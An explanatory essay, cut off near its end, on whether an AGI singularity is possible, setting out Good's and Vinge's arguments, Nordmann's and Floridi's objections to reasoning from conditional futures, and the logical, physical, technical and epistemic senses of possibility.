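# Is an AGI Singularity Possible? Hidden Assumptions and How to Judge Conditional Arguments About Future AI

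## What is an AGI singularity, and why does its possibility matter to the argument?

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), a singularity is a break in human history that would follow if AI systems began to build better AI systems and the people who started the process could no longer control it. The idea goes back to mathematicians of the mid-twentieth century. Science-fiction writers took it up, then philosophers, and now the heads of large technology companies describe its early stages as already under way. People who take the idea seriously have suggested that a singularity could end disease and poverty, and also that it could end humanity.

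Much of this writing has the same form: if a singularity is possible, or if one comes, then certain consequences would follow, and people ought to prepare. How much such an argument can support depends on what exactly would have to happen, and in what sense it could happen. Answering those questions requires some vocabulary.

### From AGI to an intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. An example would be a single system that could keep a company's accounts, draft its contracts, repair its software and learn an unfamiliar office job about as fast as a new employee. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. Musser (2026) points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that generality and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator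 is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models (programs that learn by predicting the next word of a text) were general but clumsy.

Other papers define AGI differently. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores AI systems from 0 to 100 percent on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

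The disagreement became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither named a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists. Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, when the testing software preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7 percent under the standard set-up. The organisation behind the benchmark warns against treating even a full score as proof of AGI. So two people can agree on everything Astra does and still disagree about whether AGI is here. This disagreement matters less to the question of a singularity than one might expect, because the arrival of AGI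 would not be a singularity by itself. A singularity depends on whether such systems go on to produce something much better.

That something is superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chess programs now beat every human champion, and a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in physics, law, engineering and business strategy all at once. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggests an even larger gap, with a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel told Musser that the human level "is an arbitrary point", which is the usual reason for thinking that machines would not stop there.

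Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. Suppose an AI system finds a cheaper way to train AI models. Engineers use this method to train a more capable successor, which then finds an even cheaper one. The term still applies if people take part in every step, and no system has to rewrite its own code unattended.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI capability rise very quickly. For example, an explosion would be under way if each new generation of systems used to take two years to develop, and AI systems doing the research cut that to two months with gains as large as before. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an explosion, because improvements may become harder to find as fast as the systems get better at finding them. New generations would then still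 take two years. The outcome depends on how quickly the difficulty and the systems' research ability grow, and the definition does not specify either rate.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good also guessed, plausibly, that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The passage that later writers quote is only a few lines long, but it contains a definition, an inference and a conditional claim, which do not all deserve the same confidence.

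Good first defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In the vocabulary above, this is a superintelligence. Good is only fixing the meaning of a word, and the definition would still hold even if nobody ever built such a machine.

Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". Chalmers specifies that the machine can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. If people designed the machine, then it can design something more intelligent than itself, and similar reasoning applies to the next machine and the one after. This argument is about what the machines are able to design.

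Good then moves from "could" to "would", writing that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The word "then" makes this claim conditional on an ultraintelligent machine existing. "Unquestionably" expresses Good's certainty that such a machine would lead to an explosion, not that one will ever exist. It is the hardest word in the passage to defend, because a machine able to design a better successor might never do so if its owners forbid it or the necessary hardware runs short. Chalmers is more careful. He expects the sequence "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of", and he explicitly excludes disasters and decisions to stop.

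Good concludes that once people have built one such machine, they will never need to invent anything else, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before that condition. Readers who know only the shorter version will think Good was more carefree than the full sentence suggests.

Separately from the conditional, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but this doesn't refute the conditional, since an ultraintelligent machine built later might still set off an explosion. Someone could also have accepted the forecast and doubted the explosion.

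### Vinge and three meanings of "singularity"

The name came from Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who also worked in the mathematics department at San Diego State University. Vinge used it in a 1983 opinion article and then in a much more influential paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. He considered AI as one route to it, along with computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

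The word was older. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of ever faster technical change approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, which he called "a point where our models must be discarded". Forecasters can extend a trend while humans do the inventing, but not once something smarter takes over. Good had seen the same difficulty in predicting what ultraintelligent machines would design, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

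Vinge accepted that a singularity might never happen. The brain might have ten orders of magnitude more computing power than the machines of 1992, in which case hardware progress could level off long before a singularity. But he also wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because of competition. He argued that each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a country that bans it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. This argument about human rivalry applies only once it has been established that a singularity can happen.

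Since then, the word has come to cover at least three claims. The mildest is that technical progress is getting faster. Progress can accelerate for a long time without bringing human affairs to an end. Computer speeds, for example, doubled at regular intervals for decades, and each doubling added more speed than all the earlier ones combined.

Vinge makes the bolder claim that there will be a break in history, after which life will take a form that nobody beforehand could have foreseen. The word "singularity" on its own refers to this break.

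The boldest is mathematical: some quantity goes to infinity at a finite date. The full name for this is a finite-time singularity. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reserves the bare word "singularity" for it and uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level. Hutter and Chalmers both quote an illustration that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year by the calendar, the next six months, the next three. The total time is

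2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

and an unlimited number of doublings fits in before the fourth year is out. Ordinary exponential growth never does this. A quantity that doubles every two years is about a thousand times larger after twenty years, and it is still finite at every date after that.

A singularity in the historical sense does not require infinite growth. Chalmers accepts that physical limits, such as a finite supply of energy, would stop the process, and Hutter thinks the laws of physics will likely rule out a singularity in the strict sense. Both add that human brains and present computers are probably nowhere near those limits. Showing that nothing grows to infinity therefore refutes the mathematical claim but not the historical one. Enthusiasts can make the reverse mistake by treating a steepening curve as proof that a break in history is near.

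Even careful writers sometimes use "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" interchangeably, as Chalmers does in a later reply to 26 commentaries. There is some reason to distinguish them. An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in AI capability, while the singularity is the effect people expect that increase to have on the world. AI systems could conceivably improve very quickly inside a few laboratories while hospitals, courts and building sites change about as slowly as they always have.

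The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that serious accounts of the singularity share three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as intelligence, computation per dollar or economic output, depending on the author. Discontinuity is a turning point in history, which some authors expect to last hours and others decades. Eden compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. Superintelligence, for Eden, means minds so capable that an IQ score would no longer describe them.

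Separating these parts is useful because people can accept some and reject others. If Vinge read von Neumann correctly, von Neumann's idea included acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the step to superintelligence need not be more important than earlier steps in the growth of complexity. The black-hole comparison also has a weakness, since an event horizon limits what observers can know, while a turning point is a change in the events themselves. People often fail to foresee even gradual changes.

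Eden also distinguishes a singularity produced by artificial intelligence from one in which technology amplifies human minds. An AGI singularity is the first kind. Vinge thought amplification might well be the easier way to reach a singularity.

### The "if" and what people rest on it

A conditional is a statement of the form "if A, then C", where A is called the antecedent and C the consequent. In "If the river rises another metre, the cellar will flood", the antecedent is that the river rises another metre, and the consequent is that the cellar floods. A householder who has measured the height of the cellar door can be certain of this conditional and still think such a rise very unlikely, because the conditional gives no information about how likely the rise is. Whether to move boxes upstairs tonight depends on whether the conditional is true, how likely the river is to rise that far, and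 how much effort moving the boxes would take.

The disputed argument about a singularity has a conditional in the middle:

1. A singularity is possible.
2. If it came, the stakes would be enormous.
3. So we must act now.

Few people dispute the claim about the stakes. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the potential benefits, and an end to the human race among the dangers. Authors differ widely on what "act" means. Good wanted the machine built early because he thought human survival depended on it. Vinge thought nobody could prevent the singularity but hoped people could at least influence how it began. Chalmers asks for the least, arguing that "even a small chance" of a singularity is reason enough to consider in advance how one might unfold and whether people could steer it towards a good result.

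"Even a small chance" is already a stronger premise than "possible". In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2015) criticizes a still stronger view, which he attributes to believers. On this view, superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it, and the present generation has a primary duty to prevent it or make it benign. Showing that a singularity is possible does not show that it is likely, and the two claims require very different evidence.

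Floridi objects that calling a singularity "possible" may mean only that the idea contains no contradiction, which is equally true of countless futures that nobody prepares for. Enormous stakes are not evidence that a singularity will come, because they concern only what would follow if it did. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticizes similar reasoning about nanotechnology, complaining that what is a mere possibility at the start of a sentence becomes inevitable by the end.

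## What is the objection to reasoning from "if a singularity is possible"?

The objection is that a writer introduces a future development with an "if", describes what would follow, and then asks readers to respond to the consequences, although nobody has shown that the development is likely or even feasible. Someone who raises this objection can still accept that a singularity might happen, and that it would matter enormously if it did. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, developed the objection at length in 2007. He applied it to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, and to the "human enhancement" its promoters hoped it would bring, such as indefinitely long lives, new senses, and minds linked directly to machines.

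### Foreshortening the conditional

Nordmann calls the fault "foreshortening the conditional", and his clearest example concerns immortality. He accepts that if people could ever stop ageing and become immortal, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality from someone amounted to murder. A reader can agree and still think that nobody will ever stop ageing. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that medical research can deliver immortality within a relevant time is already complicit in murder.

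The question of murder originally applied only to people who withhold a treatment in a world where it exists. The argument now applies it to people in this world, where there is no treatment, who doubt that there will be one. Checking the "if" begins with doubting it, so under this argument, checking it is itself an offence. Nordmann says the result is a duty to support the research, however remote its success may be.

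He does not attribute this extreme version to anyone. In a note he quotes the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who saw no difference between saving lives through medicine and saving them by defeating ageing. De Grey was making a moral claim about a cure and was not accusing doubters there. Other examples are closer to what people had proposed. One is that if molecular manufacturing (building products molecule by molecule) becomes achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for global abundance and a new kind of economy. Another is that if machine intelligence leads to increasingly autonomous machines, we need to change criminal law to hold the machines responsible. In both examples, only the first clause expresses uncertainty, and the second presents the need as already existing.

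Arguing from a possible singularity to a need to act now can go wrong in the same way. Vinge makes this kind of move when he goes from "can happen" to "will", though he did offer competition as a reason. The objection applies poorly to Chalmers, because he argues for the "if" at length.

### Conflation and straw men

Nordmann also describes how people can make a remote future look like more of what we already have. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan said that agriculture, plumbing, clothes and transport are all "attempts by us to transcend our nature". If so, people who approve of plumbing have little reason to object to redesigned human beings. Nordmann calls this conflation, because plumbing makes the world easier to live in but leaves people's bodies as limited as before. Similarly, a lever lets a weak person move a heavy stone without making the person strong. Nordmann thinks all known technology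 works this way, although he expects readers to produce counterexamples. Vaccination looks like one, since it changes for years how the body responds to a disease.

The corresponding move in the AI debate is to list the calculator, the chess program and the chatbot, and then present superintelligence as the next item. Superintelligence may well come next, but anyone who claims this has to show it, and the earlier items are only the start of an argument.

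The straw man in Nordmann's account is a sceptic who believes that human nature never changes, or who simply prefers things as they are. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed a test for the second fault, which is to ask someone who opposes raising human intelligence whether they would like to lower it. Someone who rejects both changes seems to believe that the present level is the best one, and Bostrom and Ord suspect a bias towards the status quo unless there is a good reason for that belief. Nordmann replies that a person may reject both changes because they refuse to treat human beings as collections of traits that engineers can increase one at a time. He also accuses Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof, and he concedes that his reply does not straightforwardly meet a second test in Bostrom and Ord's paper.

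In the AI debate too, both sides tend to explain why their opponents believe what they do before settling whether they are right. Floridi calls believers in a singularity a church and compares them to people in tin-foil hats, but neither description helps readers judge how likely superintelligence is.

### Is ethical concern too scarce for remote futures?

Nordmann's other main objection is that the debate could be a waste of time even if its participants treated the "if" honestly. He argues that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to implausible futures have less left for developments already under way.

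Nordmann and Rip (2009) detailed this charge in *Mind the gap revisited*. In 2003, three researchers in Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. By 2009, nanoethics had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip complained that much of this work was about devices that might one day read people's thoughts, while nanoethicists mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation. Doctors were already using it to treat Parkinson's disease, and it can also alter a patient's mood and even personality. They also noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for work on its ethics, because seriously discussing what a technology might do to society lends credibility to the idea that it will work.

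The editors of a book on nanoethics had defended such discussions by arguing that a sufficiently disruptive scenario deserves consideration even when it is remote, because being caught unprepared is worse than worrying about something irrelevant. Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignores the value of the other problems the same people could have worked on. They wanted ethicists to start by checking whether the promises were realistic, but saw that hardly anyone had an incentive to do so.

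The natural reply is that likelihood cannot be the only measure. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, because a fire would ruin them. Defenders of speculative ethics similarly argue that the value at stake matters most, and that a rule against speculative scenarios would leave scientists without guidance on some of the most important questions. This seems right as an argument against a ban, but it is a weaker defense of someone who drops the "if" and takes a singularity for granted. Insurers set premiums by looking at how often houses burn down, and anyone weighing the stakes of a singularity also needs at least a rough range for how likely one is.

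It is also unclear whether concern is a fixed stock. Worry about one danger may draw people away from another, or it may bring new people and money into the field. Nordmann and Rip give examples of neglected topics, but they do not measure whether the speculative work caused the neglect. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which draws on the history of environmental ethics, defends speculation differently, crediting it with bringing out values and questions that would otherwise go unvoiced.

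Nordmann grants that philosophers have long used evil demons and brains in vats to think about knowledge, and that they learn from these stories without believing them. One of his critics, the philosopher Rebecca Roache, counted such thought experiments as speculative ethics. Nordmann replied in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* that a thought experiment treats its "what if" as hypothetical throughout, while the speculation he objects to uses a "what if" to prepare people for the effects of what it imagines. On that account, a seminar on what humans would owe to a superintelligence is harmless unless someone cites it as evidence that the superintelligence is coming.

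### The contrast with global warming

Nordmann uses climate change to show how to treat an "if" properly. When people heard that the Netherlands would be under water within a few decades if current warming trends continued, they asked whether the trend was real, whether it would continue and whether anyone could stop it, rather than working out an ethics for life under water. These questions are about the present and the past, so scientists could investigate them without guessing at future inventions. Nordmann says the public and politicians looked for ways to slow the warming only after persuading themselves that the danger was real.

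The real history was less tidy than this. Politicians argued about whether warming was real long after most climate scientists had stopped, and Dutch engineers plan sea defences for a range of possible sea levels without waiting to learn which will occur. People can test the "if" while preparing in case it holds. Still, the contrast shows why Nordmann thinks other debates need more work on the present conditions that determine whether the "if" can come true.

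In his later paper, Nordmann distinguishes more sharply between "trivial" and "non-trivial" futures. A trivial future takes place in the world as we know it. For example, firefighters train for an airliner crashing into a nuclear power station. This may never have happened, but airliners do crash and there are nuclear power stations. Nordmann puts rising sea levels in the same class. A non-trivial future is a different world, set apart by technology that depends on breakthroughs nobody has yet made, and his example is again routine mind-reading. He considers it incoherent to try to anticipate the effects of such a technology, because they would depend on a society whose members had changed by living with it. He adds that looking too hard for the next era can make people overlook what already exists. Experts who expected the latest science to decide the future of energy overlooked fracking,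 which was an old idea.

On this view, a singularity is about as non-trivial as a future can be. Vinge would have to agree, because he defined it as the point where our models must be discarded. This is a problem for anyone who calls the singularity unforeseeable and then says what it will bring. It is much less of a problem for people who study what might lead up to one, because chips, research budgets and training methods all exist now. Nordmann approves of a proposal by Armin Grunwald, another philosopher of technology, to interpret imagined futures for what they reveal about the present.

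Some recent work on AI ethics limits speculation less drastically. It considers only systems that plausibly extend current ones, and assumes that they enter a society with roughly today's companies, laws and habits. Within those limits, ethicists can look for particular hazards without predicting how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents that run errands for their users would arrive in an economy where a few large platforms already hold a great deal of power. The agents could easily concentrate that power further, and designers can address that risk before the agents are widely used.

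Whether a singularity falls within these limits depends on how closely the systems that start it resemble today's and how much society has changed by then. An intelligence explosion could begin well inside the limits and end far outside them. In that case, the method would suit the first stages, when AI systems take over more of the research in existing companies, but would stop being suitable at some later point.

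In his 2007 paper, Nordmann also suggests telling a reasonable extrapolation from an idle one by checking whether the scenario underwrites research that somebody is currently funding. Surprisingly, this criterion favours people he might be expected to criticise. AGI passes easily, since several of the largest AI companies give it as their goal and spend enormous sums on it. The spending doesn't show that they will succeed, but it does mean that the attempt to build AGI is part of the present that critics like Nordmann want to "reclaim".

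### Floridi and the Four Horsemen

Floridi applied the objection directly to AI in 2015, and more rudely. Believers sometimes say that if some kind of superintelligence were to appear, we would be in deep trouble. Floridi agrees, but replies that if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse were to appear, we would be in even deeper trouble. The Horsemen bring war, famine and death in the Book of Revelation, so this conditional is hard to fault. If a true conditional about a disaster were enough to justify preparing for it, every government ought to have a plan for the Horsemen.

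This objection fully answers someone who offers only the conditional, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is as unlikely as the Horsemen. "If a large asteroid were to hit the earth, we would be in deep trouble" has the same form. Astronomers search for such asteroids, and people take that work seriously, because asteroids have hit the earth before. The asteroid and Horsemen conditionals differ only in the evidence for the "if".

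So Floridi needs a further claim to dismiss superintelligence along with the Horsemen. He argues that "true AI" is logically possible but "utterly implausible", because we have no idea how to begin engineering it and understand very little about how our own brains produce intelligence. He relies on this claim when he calls concern about superintelligence laughable. Unlike the point about the Horsemen, it can go out of date, because it is about the state of engineering in 2015.

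*Should we be afraid of AI?*, a later essay on the same theme, compares the future of AI to a dark room. A visitor could panic about monsters or turn on the light to avoid bumping into the furniture. This is good advice, and Nordmann would presumably agree, but someone who already knows the room contains only furniture doesn't need the light.

### The objection in recent debates about AI catastrophe

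In 2023, prominent AI researchers and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics have since raised the same objection against them. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) borrow Nordmann's phrase about foreshortening and examine the assumptions behind predictions in the academic literature. They searched two large databases of journal articles in September 2024 and found 233 entries, which fell to 81 after they removed duplicates and irrelevant papers. At least two of the three researchers read each remaining paper.

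Their most useful finding is that almost none of the papers discussed the conditions that advanced AI depends on, such as access to chips, investment, data centres and the political climate. The papers mostly treated AI as something that improves by itself. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who pointed to declining research productivity and the physical difficulty of making ever smaller transistors. Bareis and colleagues also found that many authors assumed machines would become conscious or self-aware without explaining how. They conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should put first.

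The finding about omissions supports Nordmann's complaint, at least for this set of papers, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. A philosopher who never mentions chips leaves a gap in the argument, but that isn't evidence that chips will run short. An intelligence explosion also doesn't require consciousness, since a machine could design better machines whether or not it felt anything. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases miss views published elsewhere. These probably include most technical reports and preprints, where much of the argument about AI progress takes place.

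More oddly, they also criticise the many papers that put probabilities on future events, including one by Turchin that gave AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving within a few years, because such figures make guesswork look precise. They often do, but someone who writes "5 percent" has not dropped the "if". Even a bad estimate addresses how likely the antecedent is and gives others something to dispute, which the foreshortened argument does not.

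Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, makes a related charge against Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* without using Nordmann's terms. According to Grba, Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world but never explains how it would come to exist, and treats its possibility as obvious. This is unfair to the book, which has a chapter on five routes to superintelligence, including AI, whole brain emulation, and biological enhancement. A reader may find all five unconvincing, but Bostrom does give reasons for thinking superintelligence is possible.

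The sceptics' case has gaps too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (January 2025) assessed the case against worrying about AI catastrophe. It found hardly any scholarly work that developed this case rigorously, so it had to piece the position together from three widely used arguments. Critics have mostly argued that the other side has not established its "if", which is easier than giving reasons to think the "if" is false.

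### How the critics' own examples turned out

Nordmann and Floridi both chose examples that could later be checked. Nordmann's came from the draft minutes of a workshop on linking brains to computers. In 2002, completely paralysed patients could use such a link to send 2 bits of information a minute. By 2006, they could send 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. According to the minutes, patients might communicate at about the speed of natural speech by 2020, "assuming a similar rate of progress".

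Nordmann suspected that the date came more from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, than from anything about brains. The arithmetic supports this. Doubling every two years from 2006 to 2020 turns 40 bits a minute into 5,120. At eight bits a letter, that is 640 letters, or somewhat over 100 words, a minute, which is close to the speed of speech. Patients' actual progress had been a twentyfold increase in four years, and at that growth rate they would have reached the same speed by about 2013. If they had instead gained the same number of bits each year, they would have been sending about 22 letters a minute in 2020. The "similar rate of progress" in the minutes therefore matches Moore's law but neither extrapolation from the patients' data.

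He also had a deeper doubt, because a thought has meaning and science had not found out how to locate meanings in the brain. On some theories, meanings exist only between people, so there would be none to find in one person's head. Nordmann concluded that no existing trend led from operating a device by concentration to the "speech-like communication of thought", and that engineers were not even at the start of one.

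Results from 2026 count against that conclusion. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, who used an implant independently every day for two years and went back to full-time work. In September the company Paradromics announced that the first person to receive its implant had spoken in real time in her own words, including on a phone call with her grandchildren. The clearest figures on speed come from China, where a woman with ALS trained for more than a month, according to Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026). She then reached about 80 Mandarin characters a minute with above 95 percent accuracy when she attempted to speak, and about 110 with above 90 percent accuracy when she spoke silently. She is a single patient,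 and the team has not yet published a paper.

Ordinary Mandarin conversation runs at well over 200 characters a minute, so even the faster figure is about half the speed of speech or less, six years after the date in the minutes. Nordmann was right to distrust the forecast, but his reason for thinking there was no path at all turned out to be wrong. He had assumed that fast communication from the brain would require reading thoughts, which nobody has shown machines can do in general. The implants instead pick up the brain activity that goes with trying to speak, and software turns it into words. A question he and Rip considered premature now has a small practical version, since the user of a device that decodes silent speech needs a way to keep some of it private.

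On July 16, 2013, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that many people in AI thought a computer was within five years of passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. As a test, Floridi bet that no program would win the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test competition, before July 16, 2018. He promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if one did. No program ever won the gold medal, and the contest was last held in 2019.

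So Floridi won, and his warning against asking people with "abundant financial reasons" whether something is possible looks sound for that forecast. But the larger claim behind the bet, that "we have no idea how to begin", is no longer a fair description of the field. In 2025 a language model passed a text-only version of the Turing test. Judges chatted for five minutes with the model and with a person, and more often than not they took the model for the human. Passing a conversation test is still a long way from superintelligence.

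These misjudgements do not make the arguments that Nordmann and Floridi attacked any stronger. Someone who was sure in 2006 that paralysed patients would soon speak through implants, based on two measurements and a curve borrowed from the chip industry, had poor grounds for that "if", even though it came partly true twenty years later. The two examples are also not a fair sample of what the critics doubted, since immortality and molecular manufacturing, both from Nordmann's paper, are still hypothetical.

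The misses do count against how both men judged which futures were incredible. One dismissed a technology because nobody understood how the brain holds a meaning, and the other because nobody understood how it produces intelligence. In both cases engineers got much further than expected without that understanding. They decoded attempts to speak instead of thoughts, and they trained networks on enormous amounts of text instead of first working out how people think. Not knowing how something could be done is a reason to doubt a confident forecast that it will be done soon, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody will find another way.

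## In what sense could a singularity be possible?

Neither Nordmann nor Floridi denied that the futures they attacked were possible in some sense. Floridi granted that true AI is logically possible, and Nordmann wrote that the breakthroughs behind human enhancement appear "theoretically possible at best". The word "possible" covers at least four claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

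### Four senses of "possible"

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. A flying pig is logically possible, but a married bachelor is not. A machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a list of all possible conversations is also logically possible. If conversations run to 1,000 characters and the keyboard has 30 keys, the list has about 10^1477 entries. The observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms, which is too few to store the list.

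Something is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and technically possible if people can build it. A ball of solid gold a kilometre across would break no natural law, but nobody can make one, because all the gold ever mined would fit into a cube with sides of about 22 metres. Technical possibility also depends on the date and the budget. A Moon landing was technically possible in 1969 but not in 1869. Everything technically possible is also physically possible, and everything physically possible is free of contradiction, but neither claim holds in reverse.

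Something is epistemically possible if nothing we know rules it out. Because this depends on what we know, something can be possible in this sense but impossible in the other three. From 1859 until November 2026, nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are distributed, was true, so it was epistemically possible that it was false. A proof then showed that its being false had been logically impossible all along. "For all we know, there could be a singularity" is a claim about epistemic possibility, and people can make it truthfully just because they know very little.

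| Kind of possibility | What would establish it for AGI | For superintelligence | For an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | A description without contradiction | A description without contradiction | A consistent model in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next |
| Physical | A physical object that already has general intelligence | Evidence that natural law permits much better thinking than a brain's | Evidence of room for many improvements before physical limits stop them |
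| Technical | A working system, or a design that people can afford and know how to carry out | A system that far outperforms the best experts in nearly every field | Measurements showing that AI systems speed up AI research faster than the remaining problems get harder |
| Epistemic | No sound argument against it | No sound argument against it | No sound argument that improvements must run out too early |

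Nordmann complains that forecasters in nanotechnology and similar fields treat physical possibility as if it were technical possibility. He borrows the point from the logician Alasdair Urquhart, who had accused philosophers of mind of ignoring how much time and memory a computation needs. A program that passes for human in conversation exists as a mathematical object, since the giant list is one. But whether anyone can build a device that runs such a program depends on materials, methods and costs.

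### The argument from the human brain

Most people who think AGI is physically possible rely on a short argument:

1. Human brains are physical objects.
2. Human brains produce general intelligence.
3. So the laws of nature allow a physical object to produce general intelligence.

This is a good argument. Someone who thinks the mind depends on an immaterial soul will reject the first premise, but everyone else should accept it, because human brains can learn languages, prove theorems and manage companies using about a litre and a half of ordinary matter and roughly 20 watts.

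It does not follow that people can build such a thing. A typical statement of the argument, in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, is that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so researchers who learn more about it can "in due course" duplicate more of its features. Only the words "in due course" connect physical possibility to technical possibility. The same essay notes that the physicist Lord Kelvin told a newspaper in 1902 that "no aeroplane will ever be practically successful". Birds had already shown that something heavier than air can fly, so Kelvin can only have been denying that people would manage it usefully. The Wright brothers flew the next year. But natural examples don't always lead to machines so quickly. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy for billions of years, but engineers have worked on fusion power since the 1950s and still have no commercial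 power station.

The brain is also evidence only for human-level intelligence. Better thinking is very probably possible too, because evolution was limited to skulls that fit through a birth canal and nerves that carry signals at around 100 metres a second, while electronic signals travel more than a million times faster. A copy of a human mind running a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. It is harder to say how far machines could surpass us in ways other than speed. We have no example of a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a mouse's, which is the gap Chalmers meant. Brains also don't show how fast one machine could produce a better one, because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

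A brain is not a digital computer, so the argument also needs a reason to think that a computer could do what a brain does. The usual reason is a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch had to specify a quantum computer, because ordinary computers can't perfectly simulate quantum systems. If he is right and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer can in principle do whatever the brain does.

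Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reply that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. They add that a simulation needs the equations and the starting state, which for a brain means describing roughly 10^26 interacting particles and an environment that constantly acts on them. Nobody could measure all that, so the objection would be decisive against a plan to copy a brain particle by particle. But AI companies have no such plan, and they may not need one, since aeroplane designers achieved flight without simulating a bird.

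Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they say their view is compatible with the brain being simulable in principle. So although they call AGI "mathematically impossible", their objection to the argument from the brain is about technical possibility.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that no machine can match a human mind relies on a 1931 result in logic by Kurt Gödel. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. For any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not provable in the system". A consistent system cannot prove this sentence, known as its Gödel sentence, and the sentence is therefore true.

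In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) concluded that minds are not machines. He argued that every machine is a physical instance of a formal system, and that for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is therefore a sentence that it cannot produce as true but that we can see is true.

The physicist Roger Penrose later gave a more elaborate version, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out in steps. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F together with the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system cannot prove it, so F does not capture all my reasoning.

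Both versions require people to know that their own reasoning is consistent. A machine can usually prove "if I am consistent, then my Gödel sentence is true", but it can't prove that it is consistent, and there is little reason to think that people do better. The logician Gottlob Frege trusted his own axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Someone who can't be sure that a few pages of axioms are consistent can't vouch for everything a human brain might conclude.

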